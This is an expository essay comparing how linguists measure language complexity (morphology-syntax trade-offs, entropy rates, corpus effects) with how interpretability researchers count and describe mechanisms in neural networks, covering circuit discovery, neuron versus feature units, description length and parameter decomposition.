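Bentz and colleagues prove that languages can trade morphology against syntax without having equal total complexity. Linguists have often assumed that a trade-off makes the totals equal, and so have treated Hockett's two claims as one. Suppose three languages score 1, 2 and 3 in morphology and 10, 6 and 2 in syntax. The trade-off is perfect, with a correlation of −1, but the totals are 11, 8 and 5, because each extra point of morphology comes with four fewer points of syntax.

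Standardising these scores turns them into −1, 0 and 1 for morphology and 1, 0 and −1 for syntax, and every total becomes 0. The languages have not changed, but the new scale makes four points of syntax worth one point of morphology. With a weaker trade-off, the totals differ even after standardising. If two standardised measures have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their sum is

√(2 + 2r)

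This is 1.41 for unrelated measures and falls to 0 only when r is −1.

Oh and Pellegrino (2022), in *Towards robust complexity indices in linguistic typology*, found a correlation of −0.79 between two measures across 1,150 Bible verses in 47 languages. By the formula, that would reduce the spread of the totals to 0.65, a little less than half its value without a trade-off. The first measure was word information density, this time relative to English. For the second, they shuffled the words of each text and checked how much worse a compression program did, which shows how much information the word order carries. They multiplied the two to estimate how much information each language makes explicit, with English at 1. The results ranged from 0.57 for Russian to 1.32 for Imbabura Quechua, a language of Ecuador, so the highest was more than twice the lowest despite the strong trade-off.

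### Word division, missing annotation and sample size

Some languages get extreme scores because of how the text was prepared. Burmese is written without spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces counts long, rarely repeated strings as words. In the Bible texts that Bentz and colleagues used, Burmese therefore ranks extremely high on type-token ratio and word information density, although linguists would not normally consider its morphology complex. Oh and Pellegrino first divided the Burmese text into words with a separate program, and in their results Burmese is one of the languages that rely most on word order.

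The Korean treebanks have the opposite problem. They list each word form, split into its parts, as its own lemma, so every lemma has exactly one form and inflectional entropy comes out at almost zero. Çöltekin and Rama, who worked with the same treebanks, found that Korean and Japanese ranked near the top on measures that need only plain text and at the bottom on those that need grammatical annotation. Both languages have complex morphology, but their treebanks lack most of the annotation that would show it. A researcher who saw only the final scores could easily mistake the low ones for a fact about the languages.

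Oh and Pellegrino also tested whether rankings depend on the amount of text. They divided their verses into as many as 60 subsets, the smallest with 19 verses, and ranked the languages again. Most languages changed rank when measured by type-token ratio or by the entropy of words. Word information density gave nearly the same ranking every time, and so did a variant of the type-token ratio that counts how many words it takes for the ratio to fall to 0.72. Oh and Pellegrino recommend these last two measures for comparing languages.

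A stable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Oh and Pellegrino compared all four measures with a score based on published descriptions of each language's grammar. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.58 for the two unstable measures, calculated on the whole text, 0.46 for word information density, and 0.29 for the variant of the type-token ratio. It is also unclear whether the grammar score is the right standard. Oh and Pellegrino calculated a second one from the number of categories a verb can express, and the two scores correlated at 0.37. Yoruba, a West African language, and Kalaallisut are far apart on the first score but tied on the second.

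### Whether measures of morphology measure one thing

Çöltekin and Rama calculated eight measures of morphology on samples of 20,000 words from each treebank. Most of the rankings looked reasonable, with Finnish and Turkish near the top and Vietnamese and English near the bottom. The measures tended to rise together, but their rank correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.91.

The highest correlation was between the number of forms per lemma and the number of mistakes a program made when trying to produce the right form of a word. This was surprising because Ryan Cotterell and colleagues had earlier found that languages with more forms tend to have more predictable ones. Çöltekin and Rama suggest that the difference comes from the data. Cotterell's team used full tables of word forms, while ordinary text consists largely of common words, which are more often irregular.

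Çöltekin and Rama then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the measures that captures the most variation among languages. That sum captured 92.62% of the variation, and they concluded that the eight measures probably reflect a single underlying dimension.

The published correlations suggest a weaker conclusion. If all eight measures are put on the same scale, the correlations imply that the best single sum captures only about 52% of the variation. The gap probably arises because the measures had very different ranges. The number of grammatical features per lemma runs from 0 to 19, while the type-token ratio runs from 0.17 to 0.59. Without rescaling, the measure with the widest range dominates the sum, and Basque, Finnish, Latvian and Turkish lead on both. The eight measures have a good deal in common, but probably not enough for one to replace all the others.

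Çöltekin and Rama also checked the measures against 28 features in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database drawn from published grammars. The features predicted every measure better than chance and reduced the average error for the combined score by 28%, a modest result, though the atlas has many gaps. Even average word length gives a rough idea of morphology. *A Measure for Transparent Comparison of Linguistic Diversity in Multilingual NLP Data* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.69 between word length and a grammar-based score in 28 languages. Vietnamese has the shortest words and the lowest score. But Chukchi, a language of Siberia, has the longest words, averaging 8.45 letters, and scores only 0.50, while Lavukaleve, from the Solomon Islands, scores 0.67 with words averaging 4.77 letters.

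### Ranking languages by how hard they are to predict

Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer (2023), in *A large quantitative analysis of written language*, came to the opposite conclusion from Bentz and colleagues. They analysed far more data, 41 collections of texts in 2,069 languages, and used a single measure, the entropy rate. This is the average uncertainty about the next word or character given everything before it. They argue that it covers all parts of a language at once, because any knowledge of grammar, sounds or vocabulary helps with prediction.

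To estimate it, they used a compression program that predicts each symbol from up to 32 previous ones. The program improves as it reads, so a short text looks less predictable than it really is. Koplenig and colleagues therefore recorded the number of bits per symbol, rₙ, after n symbols and fitted the curve

rₙ = h + A · (log n) / nᵇ

Here h is the entropy rate that the program would approach on an endless text, A is a constant, and b shows how quickly it learns.

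Languages ranked similarly by h in different collections of texts. Across 764 pairs of collections, the median rank correlation was 0.74 for words and 0.59 for characters. The results were much the same when the researchers looked only at texts in the Latin alphabet or allowed for related and neighbouring languages. If all languages were equally complex, differences in h would be accidents of the particular texts, and the ranking in one collection would not predict the ranking in another. The researchers also found that languages with more speakers tend to have higher entropy rates. The effect is small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation for every tenfold increase in speakers, but it would not exist if languages were equally complex by this measure.

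This is good evidence that written languages differ in predictability. The evidence for speech is much weaker. Koplenig and colleagues tested recordings of Bible readings in 29 languages, and the median correlation with the written rankings was only 0.11 for words and 0.43 for characters. They call these results preliminary.

Mansfield and Wilcox (2025) raise another problem in *Looking forward*. Many of the texts are translations, which could make the results misleading if translating tends to simplify a text. Translation probably doesn't fully explain the correlations. They averaged 0.69 between collections that contain the same texts in every language and 0.67 over all pairs, so the remaining pairs averaged about 0.63. Those pairs include collections such as newspapers and Wikipedia articles, though some of the other collections in them also contain translations.

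Not every measure gives such stable rankings. Chen (2026), in *How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?*, calculated the average dependency length in two treebanks for each of 38 languages. Switching from one treebank to the other reversed nearly 40% of the pairwise orderings, when random rankings would reverse 50%. By comparison, a rank correlation of 0.74 usually means that a little under a quarter of pairs change places. The two treebanks often contained different kinds of text, such as speech in one English treebank and blogs and web pages in the other. In every treebank, however, linked words were closer together than they would be in random order. Average dependency length can therefore support a general conclusion about languages, but it is a poor basis for ranking two of them.

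The entropy rate is more stable, but it can rank languages in the opposite order from description length. Koplenig and colleagues imagine two languages with the same five consonants and five vowels. In the first, every syllable is a consonant followed by a vowel. The second also allows certain groups of consonants at the start of a syllable, such as *str*, and an optional *s* or *r* at the end. The second language needs a longer list of rules, and linguists would usually call its syllables more complex. But its sounds are slightly easier to predict. After *st*, for example, an *r* is very likely. If all permitted syllables are equally common, the first language has an entropy of 2.32 bits per sound, and the second has at most about 2.19.

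The result also depends on what one counts. Koplenig, Wolfer and colleagues (2025), in *Human languages trade off complexity against efficiency*, repeated the analysis with language models ranging from simple statistical ones to neural networks, and the models' entropy rates largely agreed. Languages again differed, but those with higher entropy rates tended to need fewer symbols for the same content. If the Bible verse above carried 60 bits in both languages, English would average 5 bits per word and Kalaallisut 10. Kalaallisut would then be twice as complex as English per word but equally complex per verse.

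## Choosing which mechanism to measure

Researchers measuring a mechanism in a trained network, such as the one that closes quotations, have to decide which weights belong to it. Linguists measuring Finnish may disagree about which speakers to follow, but the language already has a name and published grammars, which the network's mechanisms lack. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, the pseudonymous essayist CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) first treated the choice of weights as a detail that a theory of circuits could fill in later, but came to see it as the main problem.

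Choosing a mechanism means deciding what counts as a single piece and which pieces to include. A piece could be a neuron, an attention head, a learned feature or a weight. To decide which pieces to include, researchers usually choose a task, such as closing a quotation, and include whichever pieces the network needs to perform it. Together, these pieces are called a task circuit.

### Neurons, heads, features and weights

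Neurons and attention heads are the obvious pieces because they are part of the network's design and everyone will count the same number of them in a given network. The usual objection is that many neurons seem to be *polysemantic*, doing several unrelated jobs. A well-known example in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a neuron has two jobs, some of its connections have nothing to do with the mechanism under study. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the same problem with attention heads, and evidence that whole layers are too coarse a unit.

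Many researchers therefore turned to *learned features*. They train a second, smaller network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, called the dictionary. Many features match a recognisable concept, but the sum only approximates the original activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the text used to train the dictionary. Dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them.

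The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from a large dictionary into a small one. Some of them improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionary had been missing information. Features in the large dictionary were often combinations of simpler ones, so they were not basic units. Leask suggests choosing a size to suit the task. That is reasonable for explaining a model, but it means that feature counts are comparable only between similar dictionaries.

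Weights have the advantage of being the same on every input, whereas activations change. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call weights the most natural components for a description that holds in every context. But the residual stream has far fewer channels than there are features, so many features share it. This creates connections between unrelated features, including some that are never active together. Counting all of these connections as edges would overestimate the size of the mechanism. Another approach, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into simpler pieces.

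### How the unit changes the score

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this well, the model must track how many characters are already in the current line, although its input consists of tokens. Several attention heads in the first layer produce this count together. Each head attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch at different points, so each is informative about a different stretch of the line.

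Taken separately, these heads look simple. As the count rises, the output of each one moves along what is almost a straight line. But the sum of the outputs is a curve. A simplified version with two heads shows how this can happen. If c is the number of characters so far, the sum is

s(c) = f₁(c) · v₁ + f₂(c) · v₂

where v₁ points east and v₂ points north. Suppose f₁ rises until the 40th character and then stays level, while f₂ is zero until the 40th character and then rises. Each head moves only along its own line, but their sum goes east and then turns north.

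In the real model, the curve bends through several dimensions, and it takes six to capture 95% of its variation. The bending keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish, which a straight line could do only with very large numbers. Scoring mechanisms by the number of dimensions in their output would give each first-layer head about 1 and the finished count about 6. Gurnee and colleagues call the counting the most complicated mechanism they studied, but examining a single head would not have revealed that complexity.

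Learned features give yet another score. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. The ten features and the curve both describe a single quantity that runs from 1 to 150, and the team describes the extra pieces as a "complexity tax" on the explanation. The curve doesn't need those extra pieces, but it takes more of the researchers' time, and the method is hard to apply unless they already know which quantity to look for.

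Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a much larger effect in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Their task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked the nodes by estimated influence on this choice, kept the top ones and *ablated* the rest, which means switching them off, in this case by setting each to its average value. They then calculated how much of the behaviour was left:

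faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. If the whole model prefers "are" by 4 points, the circuit by 3 and the fully ablated model by 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit can score 1 and still leave out parts of the model that could do the same job. Arora and colleagues therefore also ablated only the circuit, to check that the preference disappeared.

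Each neuron in a layer produces one number, and the layer mixes these numbers into the list it adds to the residual stream. For the same model and task, Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they used the neurons' own numbers as nodes than when they used the entries of the mixed list. With a better ranking of the nodes, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and the neuron circuits were about as small as those made of learned features.

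### The case for neurons in late 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling them its two poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs expanded from a single original job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

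Cammarata says the 90% depends on how weak an activation the auditor includes and on what counts as one job. Linguists face a similar choice when they count pronouns. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, since one can know what most of the parts do without knowing how they work together.

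Better evidence followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Cammarata and others, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the descriptions also passed a harder test. When the team replaced an ablated neuron with a simulation based on its description, they regained 73% of the recoverable performance loss, at least where the neuron was strongly active.

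In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they found that steering a model's behaviour through its neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

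These results make neurons a better unit for a ranking than they seemed a year or two earlier. Using neurons requires no second network, so two teams can count the same nodes. But clean neurons don't show where a mechanism ends. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and the "John" neuron takes part in recalling at least two facts. A researcher who measures the recall of each fact separately has to decide whether to count that neuron twice.

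### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when the unit and the task are agreed, several circuits may pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for all of them in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their first example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, so there are 18 connections and at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which to keep.

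Méloux and colleagues tried the two methods that researchers use on larger models. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

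The second method starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B, and not both", and another computes "A without B, or B without A". To test whether neurons hold an intermediate result, such as "A or B", researchers replace their activations with those from a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching one or the other to the neurons.

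Some of this variety is trivial. The 85 circuits include every circuit that works, so a small circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection count as two. But the two algorithms calculate different intermediate results, and the test could not distinguish between them.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues went from two neurons per layer to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they had stopped counting the densest circuits. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small networks, also found more equivalent circuits in wider layers.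 Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly related to having a single circuit. None of these networks is a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in language models, but they think someone would have to show that it is.

If a behaviour has many valid circuits, the complexity of its mechanism is undefined until someone chooses which circuit to measure. The natural choice is the smallest, just as Kolmogorov complexity uses the shortest program. Reporting the whole range of sizes would add no information, because the largest valid circuit is always the complete network, which reproduces its own behaviour. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would identify the true explanation, and ask why one extra node should rule out a different account. This matters less for a ranking by size, since two smallest circuits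 have the same size even if they use different algorithms, though they may differ in depth.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding the smallest circuit is hard in general. They studied networks made only of layers of neurons, which are also a component of transformers. One problem they analyzed is finding a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. This problem is NP-complete. If a method could always solve it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size), thousands of other problems could be solved in polynomial time too. Nobody has found such a method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

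Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network. It is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because checking a candidate then means ruling out a disagreement on any of them. If the standard assumptions of complexity theory hold, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size.

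Adolfi and colleagues also identify an easier problem, finding a working circuit and one neuron in it that it can't do without. They call such a circuit quasi-minimal. Researchers can find one by removing neurons from the full network one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change works, and the last neuron removed is essential to it, but it may contain many other neurons that it doesn't need. For single inputs, researchers can also translate the original problem into a standard logic puzzle, which existing software can often solve quickly. The proofs concern the worst case, so trained networks could be easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it.

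The size of a circuit found by such a search is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, like the size of a compressed file. If a search finds 40 nodes for one mechanism and 60 for another, the second could have the smaller minimum because the search missed a 30-node circuit. Using the same search for both makes the comparison fairer, but only if it overshoots the two minimums by similar amounts. Researchers could check this on networks as small as those of Méloux and colleagues, where they can find the true minimum by testing every possible circuit.

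### What to fix before measuring

Linguists compare languages using parallel texts, such as translations of the Bible, so that differences in length can't come from differences in content. To compare mechanisms in a similar way, researchers need to fix the unit, the task, the inputs, the error they will tolerate and the type of ablation before they measure.

Some choices in defining the unit and the task are easy to overlook. Arora and colleagues, for example, count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so a longer sentence can produce a bigger circuit. Their score is the difference between the model's preference for "are" and its preference for "is", so they measure a mechanism for choosing between singular and plural rather than one for producing a verb. A neuron that makes both verbs more likely by the same amount doesn't affect the score, so the circuit may leave it out.

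Gurnee and colleagues' work shows why the inputs matter. In lists of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where a new count of characters might sensibly begin, and some of the counting heads attend to it. When the team inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it there too, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. A circuit measured only on ordinary prose would not include this behaviour. The number of heads in the mechanism also depends on how much error is tolerated. In the same model, five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the character count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

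The type of ablation can change the count even when everything else is the same. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 on every input, and a later neuron might work only if it receives that 5. If researchers ablate by setting activations to zero, the later neuron fails, so the circuit has to include the first one. If they set activations to their average instead, the first neuron still supplies its 5, so they can leave it out.

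The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, compares models with most of these things fixed. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they tested on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The largest model is therefore simpler by share but more complex by number. Fixing the rise in error made the models comparable, but researchers still have to choose whether to divide by the size of the network, much as linguists have to choose between complexity per word and per verse.

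Such comparisons work best when different networks do the same task. Two mechanisms in one network usually do different tasks, so there is no equivalent of a parallel text. Researchers can use the same unit and type of ablation for the quotation and bracket circuits and require both to keep 95% of their performance. The two circuits may still not be equally complete, because the last 5% may consist of rare exceptions in one task and ordinary cases in the other.

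## Measuring description length

The length of a description depends on the code. For models of any kind, the standard choice is a *two-part code*. The sender first transmits a model, and then transmits the data in a code that makes use of the model:

L = L(model) + L(data given model)

A more detailed model needs more bits in the first term and usually fewer in the second. The *minimum description length* principle is to choose the model with the lowest total.

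Suppose a coin lands heads in 900 of 1,000 flips. A sender who treats the coin as fair needs 1,000 bits to transmit the results. The sender can instead use about 7 bits to state that the probability of heads is 90%, to the nearest percentage point. The flips then take only 469 bits, for a total of 476. Stating the probability to twenty decimal places would take about 66 bits and would not shorten the encoding of the flips any further.

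When researchers describe a circuit in this way, the circuit is the model and the full network's answers are the data. The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the circuit's predictions where they differ from the network's answers.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that a two-part code for a neural network requires rounding its weights to some precision, and that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two terms. They instead use a *prequential code*, which never transmits the weights. The receiver already has the inputs and the training procedure. The sender transmits the answers in blocks, and after each block both sides train the network on all the answers so far and use it to encode the next block. Early blocks take more bits because the network has learned little. As a proxy for the length of the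 model, they use the number of extra bits this code takes compared with encoding every answer with the finished network. In tests on two collections of images, this number had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap between the network's errors on new images and on the images it was trained on.

The prequential code avoids the question of precision, but it measures a whole training run. Researchers don't train individual mechanisms, such as the one that closes quotations, separately from the rest of the network, so this method can't score them separately. To score a single mechanism, researchers have to write down its parts and count the bits.

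### The bits in two small circuits

Suppose one circuit has 9 edges in a network with a million weights, and another has 7 edges in a network with a billion. The simplest code names the edges and then gives the value of each:

L(circuit) = log₂ C(N, k) + k · b

Here N is the number of weights in the network, k is the number of edges, b is the number of bits per value, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k weights out of N. With 8 bits per value, the result is as follows.

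| Circuit | Naming the edges | Giving their values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 edges among a million | 161 bits | 72 bits | 233 bits |
| 7 edges among a billion | 197 bits | 56 bits | 253 bits |

The circuit with fewer edges has the longer description because it is in the larger network. Specifying an edge takes about 28 bits there, compared with about 18 in the smaller network, because there are more weights to choose from. The description length therefore depends on the number of weights in the whole network, including those outside the circuit.

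Whether this is reasonable depends on the purpose. Someone who has to find the mechanism inside the network needs the addresses, which are longer in a bigger network, but they aren't needed to judge how elaborate the mechanism is. If the circuit with 7 edges also occurred in the smaller network, its description there would take 183 bits, 70 fewer than in the bigger one, though the circuit does the same thing in both. For comparisons between networks, it is therefore better to leave the addresses out or to use the same pool for both.

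The ranking also depends on the precision. The circuit with 9 edges has two more values to specify, so its description grows faster as b rises. The two descriptions are equally long at about 18 bits per value. At 32 bits, a common precision for weights, the circuit with 9 edges takes 449 bits and the one with 7 takes 421, so the ranking reverses.

A cleverer code can shorten either description. If the 9 edges are all the connections between three neurons in one layer and three in the next, and each layer has a thousand neurons, the code can name the six neurons instead of the edges, which takes 55 bits rather than 161. Researchers who look for such savings in only one circuit will bias the comparison, so they should choose the code before they see the circuits.

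The second term of the two-part code depends on how much data the circuit has to explain. Adding a tenth edge to the circuit in the smaller network lengthens the circuit's description by about 25 bits. If the new edge saves a hundredth of a bit per token, it offsets those bits after about 2,500 tokens. The best circuit therefore has 9 edges on a test of 1,000 tokens and at least 10 on a test of 10,000. The best description of a mechanism grows with the length of the test until no remaining edge improves the predictions.

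### Weights, activations and the computation on one input

The example is a description of weights, but researchers can also describe activations. A list of the active features and their strengths can be short, but the receiver also needs the dictionary that the features come from. Without a limit on the dictionary, one could give every input its own feature. Each description would then consist of one feature, and the dictionary would be a list of the inputs.

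Weights and activations are related, but a short description of one doesn't guarantee a short description of the other. Training produces the part of a network that turns inputs into activations. Yang and colleagues prove that the information this part contains about the training inputs can't exceed the average description length of the weights. A network with a short description therefore can't have stored much about particular inputs, but a long description doesn't mean that a network has stored a lot.

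Researchers, though, want a short description of the computation on a given input. In *parameter decomposition*, they try to get closer to this by splitting the weights into components that are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed on any one input.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, developed the first version. They treat all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers, θ, and look for components P₁ to P_C, each a list of the same length, that add up to it:

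θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Many sets of lists have this sum, so the method starts with arbitrary components and trains them to have other properties too. For each input, it estimates how strongly each component affects the network's output. Measuring this exactly would require running the network with every combination of components ablated, so Braun and colleagues approximate it from gradients, which give the effect of very small changes to the weights. The method then runs the network with only the sum of the components with the largest estimated effects as its weights. Training adjusts the components until this reduced network gives nearly the same output as the original.

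Braun and colleagues penalise the *rank* of each component to make it simple. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. A matrix of rank one responds to a single pattern in its input and outputs a single pattern, scaled by how well the input matches. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A matrix of low rank has a short description. For example, a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns contains about 2.4 million numbers, but if its rank is one, 3,840 numbers are enough to describe it. Rank is hard to reduce by training because it changes only in whole steps, so the method uses a smooth substitute based on the strengths of the rank-one parts.

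Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network passed five features through two channels, so its weight matrix had two rows and five columns. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, can split this one into at most two pieces. The new method found all five. The pieces pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average similarity of 0.998 out of 1, but were about 11% too small. Another network approximated 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, but some components also contained part of a second function. This happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

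These results show that the method can find mechanisms that share neurons. But Braun and colleagues chose how many components to keep on average before training began, so the results don't establish that the number of active components measures complexity.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

The first version would be very expensive for a language model, since every component is as large as the network. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and colleagues reduced the cost in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by splitting each weight matrix separately into *subcomponents* of rank one:

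W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Here v is the pattern a subcomponent reads and u is the pattern it writes. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. A remainder makes the sum exact, and training keeps the remainder small.

A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with a score of 1 has to stay at full strength. Subcomponents with a score of 0 can each have any strength from zero to full, in any combination, and the output should hardly change. Training can't try every combination, so it uses some random ones and some chosen by an adversary, an optimisation program that searches for the combination that does the most damage. The method is named adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, after this adversary.

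The adversary is useful because it can detect a fake decomposition. For each training input, one could invent a component that produces the right output on that input, then add a last component so that all the components sum to the network's weights. Each input would need only one component, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. Switching off all the unnecessary components at once would not reveal this, because the invented component gives the right output by itself. Switching some of them back on, as the adversary can, would reveal it, because they would interfere with the invented component.

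Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They provided 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, each token required 205 of them. Naming one of 10,000 subcomponents takes about 13 bits, so naming 205 takes roughly 2,700 bits per token. The receiver also needs the list of subcomponents, but only once.

The list of necessary subcomponents is an incomplete description of the model. With all the subcomponents but without the remainder, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the necessary subcomponents, it matched the original after 12% of its training. The list therefore saves bits in the first term of the two-part code but adds some of them back in the second.

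The number of necessary subcomponents also depends on how long the adversary searches. After 20 steps, it had found combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents that changed the model's predictions by 0.83, where 0 means no change. After 320 steps the change was 40, which is enough to ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want more resistance to the adversary, but not complete resistance. When many circuits share the same neurons, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels out. A perfect adversary could remove only the noise of one sign and let the rest add up. Every circuit would then count as necessary, including those the network isn't using.

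The choice of test can greatly change how large a mechanism appears. In one example from Bushnaq and colleagues, the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". A graph of 14 subcomponents predicts the bracket correctly if everything else is switched off, but it fails completely against the adversary. The model also gives some probability to a closing bracket earlier in the same text, after "u". When the team looked for a graph for that prediction that would hold up against the adversary, they got one with 162 subcomponents. The two predictions are not identical, but the team describes the 14 subcomponents as only the core pathways of a much more intricate computation. If a researcher measured one mechanism with the lenient test and another with the strict one, their ranking would mostly reflect the difference between the tests.

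### The penalties for rank and frequency

A rank-one subcomponent is not necessarily simple. Two unrelated circuits that are active on different inputs can add up to a matrix of rank one. A penalty on the number of necessary subcomponents does not favor separating them, because exactly one is necessary whenever either circuit is active, whether they are merged or not. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

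They therefore added a penalty for being necessary often. If a subcomponent is fully necessary at s tokens in a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to

s · log₂(1 + s)

A merged subcomponent that is necessary at 512 tokens scores about 4,609. Two separate subcomponents, each necessary at 256 tokens, have a lower combined score of about 4,099, so training favours separate subcomponents.

Description length can justify the logarithm. Rounding the numbers in a subcomponent causes a small error each time the network uses it. A subcomponent that the network uses more often causes more total error, so its numbers must be more precise, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often it is used. The derivation assumes that rounding errors do about the same damage everywhere. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely because it worked.

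### Grouping subcomponents into mechanisms

Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, but a mechanism can involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group subcomponents that tend to be necessary at the same tokens. They treat a group as necessary whenever any of its members is, and look for the grouping with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α · rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens at which group i is necessary, and rᵢ is its total rank. The logarithm is the length needed to name a group, and the other term is the length needed to describe its contents. A program starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups in pairs, usually picking the pair whose merger shortens the total description most or lengthens it least. It continues until one group is left, then returns to the point where merging stopped shortening the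 description.

The number α sets the price of describing a group's contents relative to naming it, and it has a large effect. For two subcomponents that are necessary equally often, let q be the proportion of one's tokens at which the other is necessary too. Merging them lowers the cost if

α < (q / (1 − q)) · (log₂ k) / 2

With 10,000 groups and α = 1, the program would merge two subcomponents that coincide at 14% of their tokens. With α = 10, they would have to coincide at more than 60%. A higher α therefore gives more and smaller mechanisms. Nothing in the network determines the right value, so researchers have to choose this exchange rate even though the measure has a single unit, the bit.

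Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups, because the subcomponents were usually easy enough to interpret separately. The method also misses mechanisms whose parts work at different tokens. In an attention head, for example, the part that looks for information and the part that marks where it is may never be necessary at the same token.

### What the component counts are worth

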